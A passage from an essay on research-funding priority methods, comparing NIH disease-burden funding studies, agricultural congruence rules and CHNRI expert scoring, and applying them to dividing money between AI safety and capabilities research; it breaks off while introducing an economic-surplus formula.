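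The best-known complaint about health research is about parity. The Global Forum for Health Research used the term "10/90 gap" for its claim that less than 10% of the world's health research money goes to conditions that affect 90% of its people (Rudan 2025, *Two decades of the CHNRI method*). Taken literally, this means the other 10% get at least 81 times as much research money per person. The slogan is too imprecise for calculations, since heart disease and cancer kill people in rich and poor countries alike, but it helped persuade researchers to look for better ways of setting priorities.

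Researchers have made more careful comparisons for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. In a 1999 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared the funding of 29 diseases with several measures of the harm they did. DALYs predicted funding best, but accounted for only 39% of its variation, according to *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health* (2025), which reviews this literature. The figure for 2006 was 33%.

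Whether a disease looked overfunded sometimes depended on which measure of burden Gross and his co-authors used. But on every measure, AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia got relatively generous funding, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease), conditions around birth and peptic ulcers got relatively little.

Twenty years later, the same three researchers returned to the question with a larger sample of 46 diseases in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021). The correlation between DALYs and funding was 0.30 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2019, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Funding per DALY still varied enormously between diseases. In 2019 the NIH spent about $7,300 on HIV/AIDS research for each DALY the disease caused among Americans, $1,200 on Alzheimer's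 disease and other dementias, and $22 on COPD.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, found an even weaker relationship. They followed 27 conditions from the mid-1990s to 2019 and used five measures of burden. They left HIV/AIDS out of their main results because it received so much money and caused so little burden in the US that including it almost erased the relationship between funding and DALYs. Even without it, DALYs accounted for only about 13% of the variation in funding in an average year.

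| Study | Conditions | Year of funding | Variation in funding that DALYs account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 29 | 1996 | 39% |
| Ballreich and colleagues, logarithmic scale | 46 | 2019 | 29% |
| Ballreich and colleagues, from the simple correlation | 46 | 2019 | 12% |
| Carter and Gevorkian, without HIV/AIDS | 26 | 2019 | 5% |

Much of the disagreement over 2019 is statistical. A logarithmic scale compares ratios, which reduces the influence of any one disease with a huge budget, while a comparison of raw shares depends heavily on a few extreme cases. The choice of diseases also matters. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (2022) covers 38 categories and puts the figure for 2017 at 31%. *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* covers 107 diseases in 2008 and measures burden by deaths and hospital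 stays instead of DALYs. It reports a strong relationship between burden and funding, with some evidence that money for applied work such as clinical trials follows burden more closely than other grants do.

None of these results is close to parity. On the logarithmic scale, Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease with a 1% higher burden got about 0.55% more money, whereas parity would require 1%. A disease with four times the burden therefore got about twice the funding. By the formula above, that pattern would suit research whose returns diminish much faster than logarithmically. But probably no one at the NIH made that calculation, and errors in measuring burden would also lower the 0.55% estimate.

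A disease's funding in 2008 was a much better predictor, accounting for 88% of the variation in its funding in 2019. Adding both years' burden and the cost of treatment raised this only to 89%. Changes in burden over the eleven years had almost no relationship with changes in funding (a correlation of 0.08). For the most part, the NIH seems to have based each year's budget on the previous one.

### Arguments against matching money to burden

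Carter and Gevorkian conclude that the NIH allocates money inefficiently and should match it more closely to burden. The low correlations don't prove this by themselves, because even a perfectly run funder would depart from parity where research was unusually promising or unpromising. In 1998 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, listed public health needs as only one of five criteria for the NIH, alongside research quality, scientific opportunity, a diverse portfolio and adequate infrastructure.

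The most common defence of the existing pattern is that funding follows scientific opportunity. Ballreich and colleagues have a good answer to this. Opportunities come and go, but the allocation barely changed between 2008 and 2019, so opportunity could explain it only if almost exactly the same diseases were ripe for a breakthrough in both years. A better explanation is that researchers and institutions have spent years on particular diseases and argue for keeping their funding. Keeping it is not always wasteful, since a team with twenty years of experience may use money better than a new one.

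Spillovers are a stronger objection. Research on HIV drugs contributed to similar treatments for hepatitis C, and research on how HIV attacks the immune system has helped with other diseases, as Carter and Gevorkian acknowledge. Comparing HIV funding only with the burden of HIV therefore undervalues the research. A lot of basic research also can't be assigned to any disease in advance. The 46 diseases that Ballreich and colleagues studied account for about 60% of NIH funding.

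The burden figures also cover only Americans, while most people with HIV live elsewhere. A funder who counted everyone would find HIV research much less generously funded relative to its burden. A burden can also be low because earlier research worked. HIV/AIDS fell from 0.6% of American DALYs in 2008 to 0.4% in 2019, which could be a reason to spend less on it or to continue a successful programme. To decide, the NIH would have to know how much of the remaining burden new research could remove, which DALYs don't measure.

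The rise in dementia funding shows what can happen when a funder corrects a supposed imbalance quickly. Congress directed a large increase to Alzheimer's research in 2016, and by 2019 the NIH was spending $2.4 billion a year on dementias, up from $530 million in 2008 after adjusting for inflation. Dementias' share of the US disease burden had barely changed. According to Carter and Gevorkian, the increase overloaded NIH staff, and some researchers added references to Alzheimer's disease to grants that had little to do with it. The same could easily happen with AI safety, where the boundary between safety and capabilities research is already unclear. A funder who suddenly quadrupled the safety budget would give many researchers a reason to relabel their work.

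### Splitting an AI budget by the stakes

To apply the rule to AI, a funder has to express both sets of stakes in the same unit. In the shared example, the chance of extinction is 1% over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of average consumption. Each person's expected loss from one year of risk is therefore 0.1% × 180 = 0.18 years, or 18% of a year's consumption.

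For capabilities, suppose that a year of research permanently raises everyone's consumption by 1%. Discounting makes benefits count for less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a permanent gain of 1% is worth 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, or 50% of one year's consumption. Safety's parity share is then

18/(18 + 50) = 26%.

If the year of research raises consumption by 3% instead, the gain is worth 150% of a year's consumption and safety's share drops to 11%. If it raises consumption by 1% but the risk is ten times higher, at 1% a year, the expected loss is 180% of a year's consumption and safety's share is 78%.

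Risk and progress have to be measured over the same period. Ten years of risk bring a loss of 180%, and ten years of progress, at 50% for each year, come to 500%, so the correct share is again 26%. Comparing ten years of risk with a single year of progress would also give 78%, wrongly.

A less obvious mismatch is that the loss from extinction covers only people now alive, while the gain from permanently higher consumption also includes people born later. If the funder counts only the next 40 years of higher consumption, roughly the rest of an average person's life, the gain is worth 27% of a year's consumption instead of 50%, and safety's share rises from 26% to 40%. Counting future generations on both sides would also raise safety's share, because they would lose everything in an extinction but gain 1% more consumption from the research.

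The 26% figure also depends on research being equally productive, in proportional terms, in the two fields. If doubling the capabilities budget would increase the year's gain in consumption by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%, then doubling the safety budget would have to cut the year's risk by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. There is no particular reason why these effects should match. For crops, the assumption at least compares similar things, since a 10% better yield means much the same for wheat as for maize.

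The next table shows how safety's share depends on how fast returns fall. The middle column is the parity rule. One outer column uses the square root (*b* = 0.5), for returns that fall slowly, and the other uses the formula with a ceiling, for returns that fall quickly.

| Yearly risk and yearly gain | Returns fall slowly | Parity | Returns fall quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk, 3% gain | 1% | 11% | 26% |
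| 0.1% risk, 1% gain | 11% | 26% | 38% |
| 1% risk, 3% gain | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| 1% risk, 1% gain | 93% | 78% | 65% |

The funder should concentrate on whichever programme has more at stake when returns fall slowly, so safety's share ranges from 1% to 93%. When returns fall quickly, both programmes soon run out of good uses for money, and safety's share stays between 26% and 65%. A funder who knew only that returns fall quickly could therefore rule out a very small safety budget in all four cases.

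Most of these shares are well above the roughly 5% of research money that safety gets now. Alston, Norton and Pardey describe two ways of measuring such a gap. One is the congruence ratio, a programme's share of the money divided by its share of the value. In the 26% case this is 5/26, or about 0.2, for safety and 95/74, or about 1.3, for capabilities. The other is an index that starts at 1 and subtracts, for each programme, the squared difference between the two shares. In the same case the index is 0.91, close to the 1 that would mean exact parity, even though safety gets only about a fifth of its parity share. The ratio is therefore much more informative when there are only two programmes.

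If the rule's assumptions held, the next dollar would do about seven times as much good in safety as in capabilities. Dividing each programme's stakes by its share of the money gives a marginal return of 18/5 = 3.6 for safety and 50/95 = 0.53 for capabilities. The advantage falls to about four times if the current safety share is really 8%, and rises to about 36 times if it is 1%.

### A loss with no record

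Crop values and disease burdens come from records. Fuglie and colleagues could look up the 2017–2019 rice harvest, and the NIH can look up how many Americans died of lung cancer. The recorded burden of AI-caused extinction is zero and would stay zero until an extinction happened, so a rule based on past burden would give no money to preventing one. New diseases pose the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a table of disease burden for 2018 had no entry for COVID-19.

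The funder can instead use expected burden. A 0.1% yearly risk of death for 330 million Americans means 330,000 expected deaths a year, or about 13 million DALYs at 40 lost years each. Ischemic heart disease, the largest of the 46 diseases that Ballreich and colleagues studied, accounted for 8.9 million DALYs among Americans in 2019. The risk would therefore rank first by expected burden, even though it wouldn't appear in the table of recorded burden. That ranking depends on the 0.1% probability, which was chosen for illustration.

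The probability of extinction matters more than any other input. If the gain in consumption stays at 1% and the chance of extinction over ten years falls to 0.1%, safety's parity share is 3%. If that chance rises to 25%, as in the lower of the two scenarios in Gan's model of computing power, the share is 90%. Informed people hold views across this whole range, and there is no equivalent of harvest statistics to show who is right.

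A funder who can't choose between risk estimates should average the probabilities, not the budget shares, because the expected benefit of safety research depends on the average risk. Suppose the funder thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The parity shares for these risks are 3% and 78%, which average to 41%. But the average risk is 0.505% a year, which makes the expected loss 91% of a year's consumption and the correct parity share 91/(91 + 50), or 65%. This is closer to the share for the higher estimate because that estimate accounts for most of the expected loss. A funder who gives even modest credence to a high risk will therefore get a large safety share from this rule, and a careless guess about that credence will have a large effect on the share.

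The gain from capabilities and the discount rate are also uncertain. At a discount rate of 4% a year instead of 2%, the 1% gain is worth 25% of a year's consumption and safety's share is 42%. At 1% a year, the gain is worth 100% and the share is 15%. The share varies less with the discount rate than with the probability of extinction, but 15% and 42% would still mean very different budgets.

The rule also doesn't show whether the budget it divides is the right size. If both programmes deserved twice as much, the parity shares would be the same. A model can also use the value-of-life figure behind the 180 years to calculate how much to spend on reducing the risk.

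### A poor decision rule or a starting point

Alston and colleagues conclude that congruence and precedence "are likely to be poor decision rules". They show why by comparing congruence with a fuller index of what a programme returns for its cost. The index multiplies four things:

- the value at stake per dollar of research
- the probability that the research succeeds
- the proportional improvement if it does
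- the proportion of users who adopt the result.

Congruence uses only the first factor. It ranks programmes correctly if the product of the other three is the same for every programme and the benefits arrive at similar times.

AI safety and capabilities projects probably differ in their chance of success and in how widely developers adopt the results. Companies readily adopt capabilities advances because they can sell the results, whereas a safety technique that slows a product down may go unused. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety project has a 30% chance of success and half of the relevant developers would adopt the result, while a capabilities project has an 80% chance of success and 90% would adopt it. Suppose also that success brings the same proportional improvement in both. Multiplying the chance of success by the adoption rate gives 0.15 for safety and 0.72 for capabilities.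 Applying these factors to stakes of 18 and 50 gives 2.7 and 36. Under these assumptions, safety's share falls from 26% to 7%, which removes most of the case for a larger safety budget.

The adjustments could equally favour safety. If safety still has easy discoveries left, doubling its budget may bring a larger proportional improvement than doubling the much bigger capabilities budget. Alston and colleagues also point out that research is worth more if its results stay useful for longer. This could favour either programme, because a method for inspecting today's models may not work on their successors, and a training trick may go out of date just as soon.

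Their criticism of congruence is milder than the verdict suggests. They call it a distinct improvement on precedence, because it considers how much is at stake and how much research is already under way, and they think it useful for finding programmes whose funding looks low for their size. They also mention a version of the rule by two other economists, Byerlee and Morris, that multiplies the value of production by expected research progress, the strength of local research and the incidence of poverty. Adding enough corrections of this kind turns parity into a scoring model.

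Fuglie and colleagues, who know the handbook's objections and cite it, defend the rule more modestly as an objective basis for starting a discussion, and ask that any departure from it have a clear justification. This is reasonable for crops, because everyone can agree on roughly what the rice harvest is worth, and people can go on to debate whether rice research deserves more or less than its share. The defense is weaker for AI, where the starting point can be anywhere from 3% to 90%.

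Asking for a justification is still useful, because a funder can run the calculation backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be for a given share to be right. In the example with a 0.1% yearly risk and a 1% gain, the present 5% share is right if doubling the safety budget brings about one-seventh of the proportional improvement that doubling the capabilities budget brings. For the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues called for, safety research would have to be about 1.4 times as productive as capabilities research in the same sense. If a year of capabilities research raises consumption by 3% instead, the present share is right if safety research is a little under half as productive, which is easy to believe. If the yearly risk is 1% and the gain 1%, the figure falls to about one-seventieth, and a funder who accepts that risk but keeps safety at 5% should be able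 to explain why safety research is so unpromising.

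## Asking experts to score research options

A funder without data such as harvest statistics or death records can still use a scoring model, which turns experts' ratings into one number per research option. Agricultural and health researchers have used such models for decades, and AI researchers have recently started running similar exercises. The AI exercises have so far ranked risks, or options within safety and security, but a funder could design one that also includes capabilities research.

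### Combining the ratings

The soundest agricultural scoring model is the index that Alston and colleagues compare with congruence. This index multiplies the value of production by the expected yield change, the probability of success and the adoption rate, then divides by the research cost. For a crop worth $500 million a year, a project with a 50% chance of raising yields by 10% on the 40% of farms that would adopt it has an expected gain of $500 million × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or $10 million a year. If the research costs $2 million, the score is 5. The index is only a rough substitute for economic surplus, partly because it counts gains that arrive in three years the same as gains that arrive in twenty.

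Many scoring exercises add ratings together instead of multiplying them, which can give absurd results. If no farmer would adopt the new seed, the research is worthless, and multiplying the ratings gives zero. But a panel that rated the same project out of 10 on each factor might give it 8, 8, 8 and 0, for an average of 6. A safety technique that no AI company would use could score well in the same way.

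Overlapping criteria cause another error. One study for the CGIAR scored crops on both the value of production and the amount of usable land, which largely counts a crop's size twice. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it scored "severity of harm" and "number of people affected" separately. Some criteria even favor the wrong options. Several studies gave extra credit to crops that employ many people, on the theory that research would help them. But if people buy little more of a crop when it gets cheaper, higher yields reduce the number of workers farms need, and the crops that employ the most people could lose the most jobs.

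### Four rankings of the same three programmes

Funders with several goals usually give each one a weight. Alston and colleagues show that a weight means little unless the funder also specifies how to measure the goal. In their example, a funder puts 50% of the weight on a programme's overall efficiency score, 30% on its benefits to a priority region and 20% on its effect on small farms. The funder could measure the effect on small farms by the fraction of the crop that those farms grow or by the number of small farmers who grow it.

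| Programme | Efficiency | Regional benefit | Fraction from small farms | Number of small farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 200 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

With the fraction, programme A scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 11.52. With the number of farmers, the last term becomes 0.2 × 200 and A scores 51.5. The next table shows these results and two attempts to fix them.

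| Method | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figures, fraction from small farms | 11.52 | 10.56 | 7.5 | A, B, C |
| Raw figures, number of small farmers | 51.5 | 210.5 | 2,007.4 | C, B, A |
| Each figure divided by its column total, using the fraction | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | B, C, A |
| Each figure replaced by its rank (3 = best) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | B, A, C |

Every row uses the same programmes and weights. The small-farms criterion barely affects the result when the funder uses the fraction, because the figures are so small, but it alone decides the order when the funder uses the number of farmers. Dividing each figure by its column total puts the criteria on a similar scale and produces a third order, though criteria whose values vary more between programmes still have more influence. Replacing figures with ranks produces a fourth order but discards information, because the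 gap between 1,000 farmers and 10,000 then counts the same as the gap between efficiency scores of 15 and 20.

Alston and colleagues don't say which of the four is right, but they recommend measuring every goal as a part of the total benefit, so that all the criteria share a unit. For small farms, that means multiplying the efficiency score by the fraction of the crop from small farms, which gives 2 for A, 4.5 for B and 5 for C. The weighted scores are then 11.9, 11.4 and 8.4, so A narrowly comes first. They also advise starting with all the weight on efficiency, raising the other weights step by step and showing the funder how the ranking changes. They admit this is circular, because the funder chooses weights by looking at the rankings they produce. It's still better than fixing the weights in advance without knowing how they affect the ranking.

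### The CHNRI method, step by step

Health researchers avoid mixing units by asking experts yes-or-no questions. The CHNRI method is the best-known way of doing this, with more than 200 published studies according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*. Rudan, who led its development, describes a process that organisers can run cheaply by email:

1. The organisers define the context. They specify the place, the population, the disease, the time within which they expect results (usually ten years) and how much risk the funder will accept.
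2. They choose the criteria. The standard five ask whether researchers could answer the question ethically, whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention, whether health services could deliver and afford it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reach the most vulnerable people.
3. Dozens of experts each propose several research ideas. The organisers merge duplicates and usually end up with no more than 200.
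4. Experts judge every idea on every criterion, entering 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if they are informed but undecided. They leave a blank if they don't know enough to judge.
5. The organisers average the answers for each criterion, ignoring blanks, and then average the criteria to get the idea's final score.

Suppose 50 experts consider whether researchers could answer a question, and 30 say yes, 8 are undecided, 7 say no and 5 leave a blank. An undecided answer counts as half a yes and blanks are excluded, so the score for this criterion is (30 + 4)/45, or 76%. If the idea gets 80%, 70%, 40% and 54% on the other four criteria, its final score is the average of all five, 64%.

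The method also lets people outside the panel, such as patients or members of the public, set weights. They rank the five criteria from 1 (most important) to 5. The organisers then calculate each criterion's weight by dividing 3 by its average rank, because 3 would be the average rank if all five mattered equally. If outsiders give disease prevention an average rank of 2, its weight is 3/2 = 1.5. Suppose the other four criteria tie, with an average rank of 3.25 and a weight of 0.92 each. The idea's final score then falls from 64% to 61%, because disease prevention has the 40% score in the example and now counts for more.

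The final score is an average across five criteria, so an idea that is perfect on four but impossible to research still gets 80%. The designers anticipated this and let outsiders set a minimum score for each criterion. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues (2016), in a paper from the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, found that few exercises used minimums and that these were typically 25–30%, too low to exclude much.

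Yes-or-no answers also show how many experts expect a substantial benefit, but not how large they expect it to be. If 90% of the panel expects one idea to help modestly and 60% expects another to save ten times as many lives, the first idea scores higher. This may be tolerable when every idea concerns the same disease, but it would be a serious flaw when comparing cheaper software with a lower risk of extinction.

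### How many experts, and which ones

Rankings change little once about 50 people have scored the ideas. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in another paper from the series, used an exercise on newborn health in which 91 experts had scored 205 ideas. They drew 1,000 random samples of experts at each of several sizes, from 15 to 90, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full panel's. Samples of 15 experts typically matched 12 of the 20, samples of 55 matched 15, and larger samples did little better. Chance alone would have matched about two. Across all 205 ideas, the typical correlation between a sample's ranking and the full panel's reached 0.95 at 45 experts.

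This is good evidence that asking another hundred similar people would be a waste of time. But it comes from a single exercise, and it shows that the ranking is stable rather than accurate, because nobody knows which 20 ideas were the best. In the same data, the 61 researchers and the 30 other participants agreed on only 10 of their top 20 ideas. Some of that disagreement is due to chance, since a group of 30 is small. But experts in poorer countries also gave consistently more optimistic scores than those in rich ones. Their median score for the potential to prevent disease was 54, compared with 32 in rich countries, and their median for equity was 72, compared with 48.

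An experiment that Rudan describes comes closer to testing accuracy. About 200 specialists answered factual questions with numerical answers. Their average answers were close to the truth in their own field, worse on general knowledge and useless in a field they knew nothing about. Predicting what research will achieve is harder than recalling facts, so the result probably overstates the accuracy of expert panels. But it suggests that a large panel can't make up for ignorance of the subject.

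The designers of CHNRI wanted experts to judge the ideas and a broader public to set the weights. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues found that only 12 of the first 50 exercises involved outside stakeholders, and five of those reused weights from one earlier survey. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) later counted 13 among the same 50. When organisers recruited their own stakeholders, the groups were small and often included researchers and officials. The top 20 ideas in South Africa's national exercise and the top 15 in India's were the same with and without the weights.

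To try to fill the gap, Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues paid 1,051 people in 73 countries to rate the importance of 15 criteria on a five-star scale (*Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, 2019). The five standard criteria all averaged between 4.32 and 4.42, so weights in proportion to those averages would differ by only about 2%. People tend to rate everything as important when the scale lets them, whereas ranking the criteria or dividing a fixed sum among them forces people to favour some over others.

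At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in March 2009, sixteen representatives of funding bodies looked at 50 research priorities, the top ten from CHNRI exercises on each of five causes of child death (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016). They ranked each set of ten by how likely their organisations were to fund each priority, and divided a hypothetical $100 among the ten on the same basis. An equal split would have given each priority $10, but the average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, even though all 50 had come near the top of the experts' lists. The funders said they also cared about novelty, value for money and how an idea fitted their existing investments. Their answers were guesses about what their organisations would fund, which may differ from what those organisations ought to fund.

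### Scoring exercises in AI

The closest AI equivalent is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They gave each area two ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

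- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives what the survey calls an area's promise, with a maximum of 25.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
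|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

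The tractability question is better than any in the standard CHNRI list because it specifies a sum of extra money. Experts rated eight areas, including supply-chain security and secure hardware for running models, as very important but not tractable with that sum. A funder with $10 million should not start with these areas, though one with $200 million reasonably might.

The order of the top five means little because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who gave the first area 5 for importance had given it 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. The survey averaged about five assessments per area, a tenth of the number at which the newborn health rankings became stable. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. They recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose publications they had used to define the areas, so many respondents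 were probably rating their own specialism. That may help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

The units problem also applies here, because the ranking can depend on how the answers are numbered. An area that scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability has a promise of 5, which beats the 4 of an area that scores 2 on both. If the same five answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the results become 0 and 1, and the order reverses. The top five areas happen to keep their order on both scales.

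*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the security company Irregular, describes a 2026 agenda with separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Irregular wrote the agenda with RAND, a policy research organisation, and others, drawing on more than 20 experts from AI companies, other industries, government and universities. The cost-effective priorities are basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and incident response procedures. The most important ones tend to need large government programmes or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. A funder deciding where to put the next dollar should generally start with the cost-effective list.

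Both exercises rank work within safety and security. Neither compares the good that $10 million would do there with the good it would do in capabilities research, so neither can be used to set the safety share.

The largest recent exercise ranks risks instead of research options. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see how the group answered and revise their answers. They estimated how bad each risk could become by 2030 if organisations carried on as now, and if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as now. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks or weapons, still had more than a 10% chance in their estimates even with efforts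 to reduce them.

A scoring exercise could use these estimates to describe what is at stake. They can't replace the shared example's 1% chance of extinction, because "catastrophic" here includes a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The gap between the two scenarios suggests how much the experts expect practical precautions to help, but most of those precautions are probably things organisations already know how to do, so the value of new research would have to be estimated separately.

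### An exercise that includes both kinds of research

To compare capabilities research with safety research, an organiser would need to list both kinds. Each item should be a specific proposal of the same size, such as $10 million over two years, as in the IAPS survey. "Interpretability" is too vague to score against "a training method that halves the cost of a given level of performance". The descriptions should also leave out the labels "safety" and "capabilities", since people may give higher scores to their own side.

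The criteria have to allow either kind of option to do well. The IAPS question about importance would give capabilities research almost nothing, however much good it did, and a question about economic growth would do the same to safety research. A fairer set would ask four things about every option:

- Would the research achieve its technical aim with this money?
- Would AI developers or users adopt the result?
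- How much would it improve ordinary life, through income, health or convenience?
- How much would it reduce severe harm, or increase it?

The last question needs room for negative answers, because some research makes severe harm more likely. The CHNRI scale stops at zero.

Choosing the panel is harder, because the people who know most about a project often hope to work on it, and the experiment with factual questions suggests that people from an unrelated field would be little help. One solution is to follow Ruttan's division of labour. About 50 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers would answer the first two questions, leaving blanks where they didn't know enough. Economists, forecasters and specialists in particular harms would answer the other two. The organiser would publish each group's averages separately and give the groups equal influence whatever their size. Because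 the proposals last two years, the organiser could also check afterwards whose technical forecasts had been right.

Even if the panel scored every project perfectly, the result could depend on one weight. Here are invented scores for two capabilities projects (the first two rows) and two safety projects. For simplicity, none of the projects increases severe harm.

| Option | Would work | Would be used | Improves ordinary life | Reduces severe harm |
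|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | 80 | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| Medical research assistant | 60 | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 70 | 60 | 35 | 80 |
| Deception detector | 40 | 45 | 20 | 90 |

The next table shows the final scores when severe harm gets 10%, 25% or 50% of the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally.

| Option | 10% weight | 25% weight | 50% weight |
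|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | 73.0 | 62.5 | 45.0 |
| Medical research assistant | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 57.5 | 61.3 | 67.5 |
| Deception detector | 40.5 | 48.8 | 62.5 |

At a weight of 10%, both capabilities projects rank above both safety projects. At 50%, the safety projects take the top two places. Weighting all four criteria equally, at 25% each, puts cheaper training first, but monitoring overtakes it when the weight rises to just over 26%, so the seemingly neutral choice of equal weights decides the winner. Weights mattered much less in the South African and Indian health exercises, perhaps because the leading ideas did well on most criteria. Capabilities and safety projects tend to have opposite strengths, so an AI exercise would be much more sensitive to the weights.

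A funder can make scoring less arbitrary by asking for quantities and multiplying them, as in the agricultural index. Suppose that monitoring, if it worked and everyone used it, would cut the shared example's ten-year extinction risk by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, this reduction is worth about 16 hours of consumption per person. Multiplying by a 70% chance of success and 60% adoption leaves 6.6 hours. Suppose also that cheaper training would permanently raise consumption by 0.001%. At a 2% discount rate, that is worth 4.4 hours per person, or 3.2 hours after multiplying by an 80% chance of success and 90% adoption. Monitoring is then worth about twice as much as cheaper training for the same $10 million.

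No one had to choose a weight for severe harm in this calculation, because the 180 years and the 1% risk determine how much that harm counts. If the risk is instead 0.1% and monitoring still removes a thousandth of it, monitoring is worth only a fifth as much as cheaper training. People can at least use evidence to argue about a probability, which is difficult to do with a weight of 26%.

### Turning a ranking into a budget

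As with the scores for rice and wheat, scores of 67.5 for monitoring and 45 for cheaper training don't mean monitoring should get one and a half times as much money. The panel judged only one $10 million proposal of each kind, so the funder needs another rule to turn the ranking into a budget.

The simplest rule is to fund projects in order of rank until the money runs out. Alston and colleagues accept this only if the ranking measures benefit per dollar, as their index does. Funders could instead divide the money in proportion to the scores. With $20 million and the four invented projects, the two rules give safety very different shares of the money.

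| Weight on severe harm | Safety share, funding the top two projects | Safety share, in proportion to scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 41% |
| 25% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% | 58% |

The proportional rule produces more moderate splits because there are two projects of each kind and none has a very low score, so neither side can get much less than half. A side can also raise its share by submitting more proposals. If safety researchers added a third project that scored 50, safety's share at the middle weight would rise from 47% to 57%, even though the new project would score lower than three of the original four.

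A better approach is to score each project in instalments. The panel would score the first $10 million for monitoring, then the next $10 million assuming the first had been spent, and so on. The funder could then pay for instalments in order of benefit per dollar, as in the ten-unit example. But the survey would be several times longer, and experts would have to predict how fast returns fall.

### What the choice of panel can decide

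Suppose safety researchers give monitoring an average score of 75 and cheaper training 55, while capabilities researchers give them 55 and 70. On a panel of 50 with 20 safety researchers, cheaper training scores higher, 64 to 63. With 25 safety researchers, monitoring scores higher, 65 to 62.5. The organiser's choice of whom to invite would therefore decide which option ranks first. Inviting more people in the same proportions would make either result more stable, but not more correct.

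The first CHNRI exercise relied on six South African experts, and *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* (2007) acknowledges a valid concern that the choice of those experts could significantly affect the outcome. Low response rates make this problem worse, since the organiser doesn't control who answers. About 90% of the people invited to the IAPS survey did not take part. There is also little direct evidence on how much the method itself matters. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025) says researchers still need to test the hypothesis that expert panels and public participation favour different kinds of proposals.

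Supporters of CHNRI can reasonably answer that the method was never meant only to find the best research. Rudan names consensus as one of the main problems it had to solve, because people have to accept the result even when their own favourite ideas lose. That is why the method uses published criteria, large panels in which no one person has much influence, and numerical records that let anyone recalculate the ranking. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to accept an exercise as fair and legitimate if it ignores the values of the wider society. By that standard, most of the first 50 exercises were incomplete. It was also unclear whether they changed what funders did. In 2017 Rudan and his co-authors were still proposing interviews to find out whether the main funders had heard of the method.

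Legitimacy could matter more in AI than in child health, because the companies that know most about the research also profit from some of it. A company that chose its own panel and published only the final ranking would persuade few people outside it. If it also published each scorer's answers, field and employer, a government or a philanthropist could drop the scorers it distrusted, set its own weight for severe harm and see whether the ranking changed.

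## Estimating the economic gains from capabilities research

Economic surplus analysis measures what research is worth to the people who make and buy a product. Alston and colleagues prefer it to congruence and scoring, which they treat as shortcuts. It needs more data than either, including a forecast of how far research will cut costs, but it gives a result in dollars, which a funder can compare with the cost of the research.

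### The gain from cheaper production

A supply curve shows how much producers will sell at each price. It slopes upwards because high-cost producers sell only when the price is high. Research that makes production cheaper moves the curve down, so producers will sell the same amount at a lower price. The demand curve, which shows how much people will buy at each price, stays where it was. The market therefore settles at a lower price and a larger quantity.

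Suppose farmers sell 10 million tonnes of a crop a year at $100 a tonne, and research cuts the cost of growing each tonne by $10. The saving on the original 10 million tonnes is $100 million a year. Buyers also take some extra tonnes at the lower price, and those are worth more to them than they now cost to grow. For a market without foreign trade, the total gain is

gain = *K* × *P* × *Q* × (1 + 0.5 × *Z* × *n*), with *Z* = *K* × *e*/(*e* + *n*).

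- *K* is the cost reduction as a fraction of the original price.
- *P* and *Q* are the original price and quantity.
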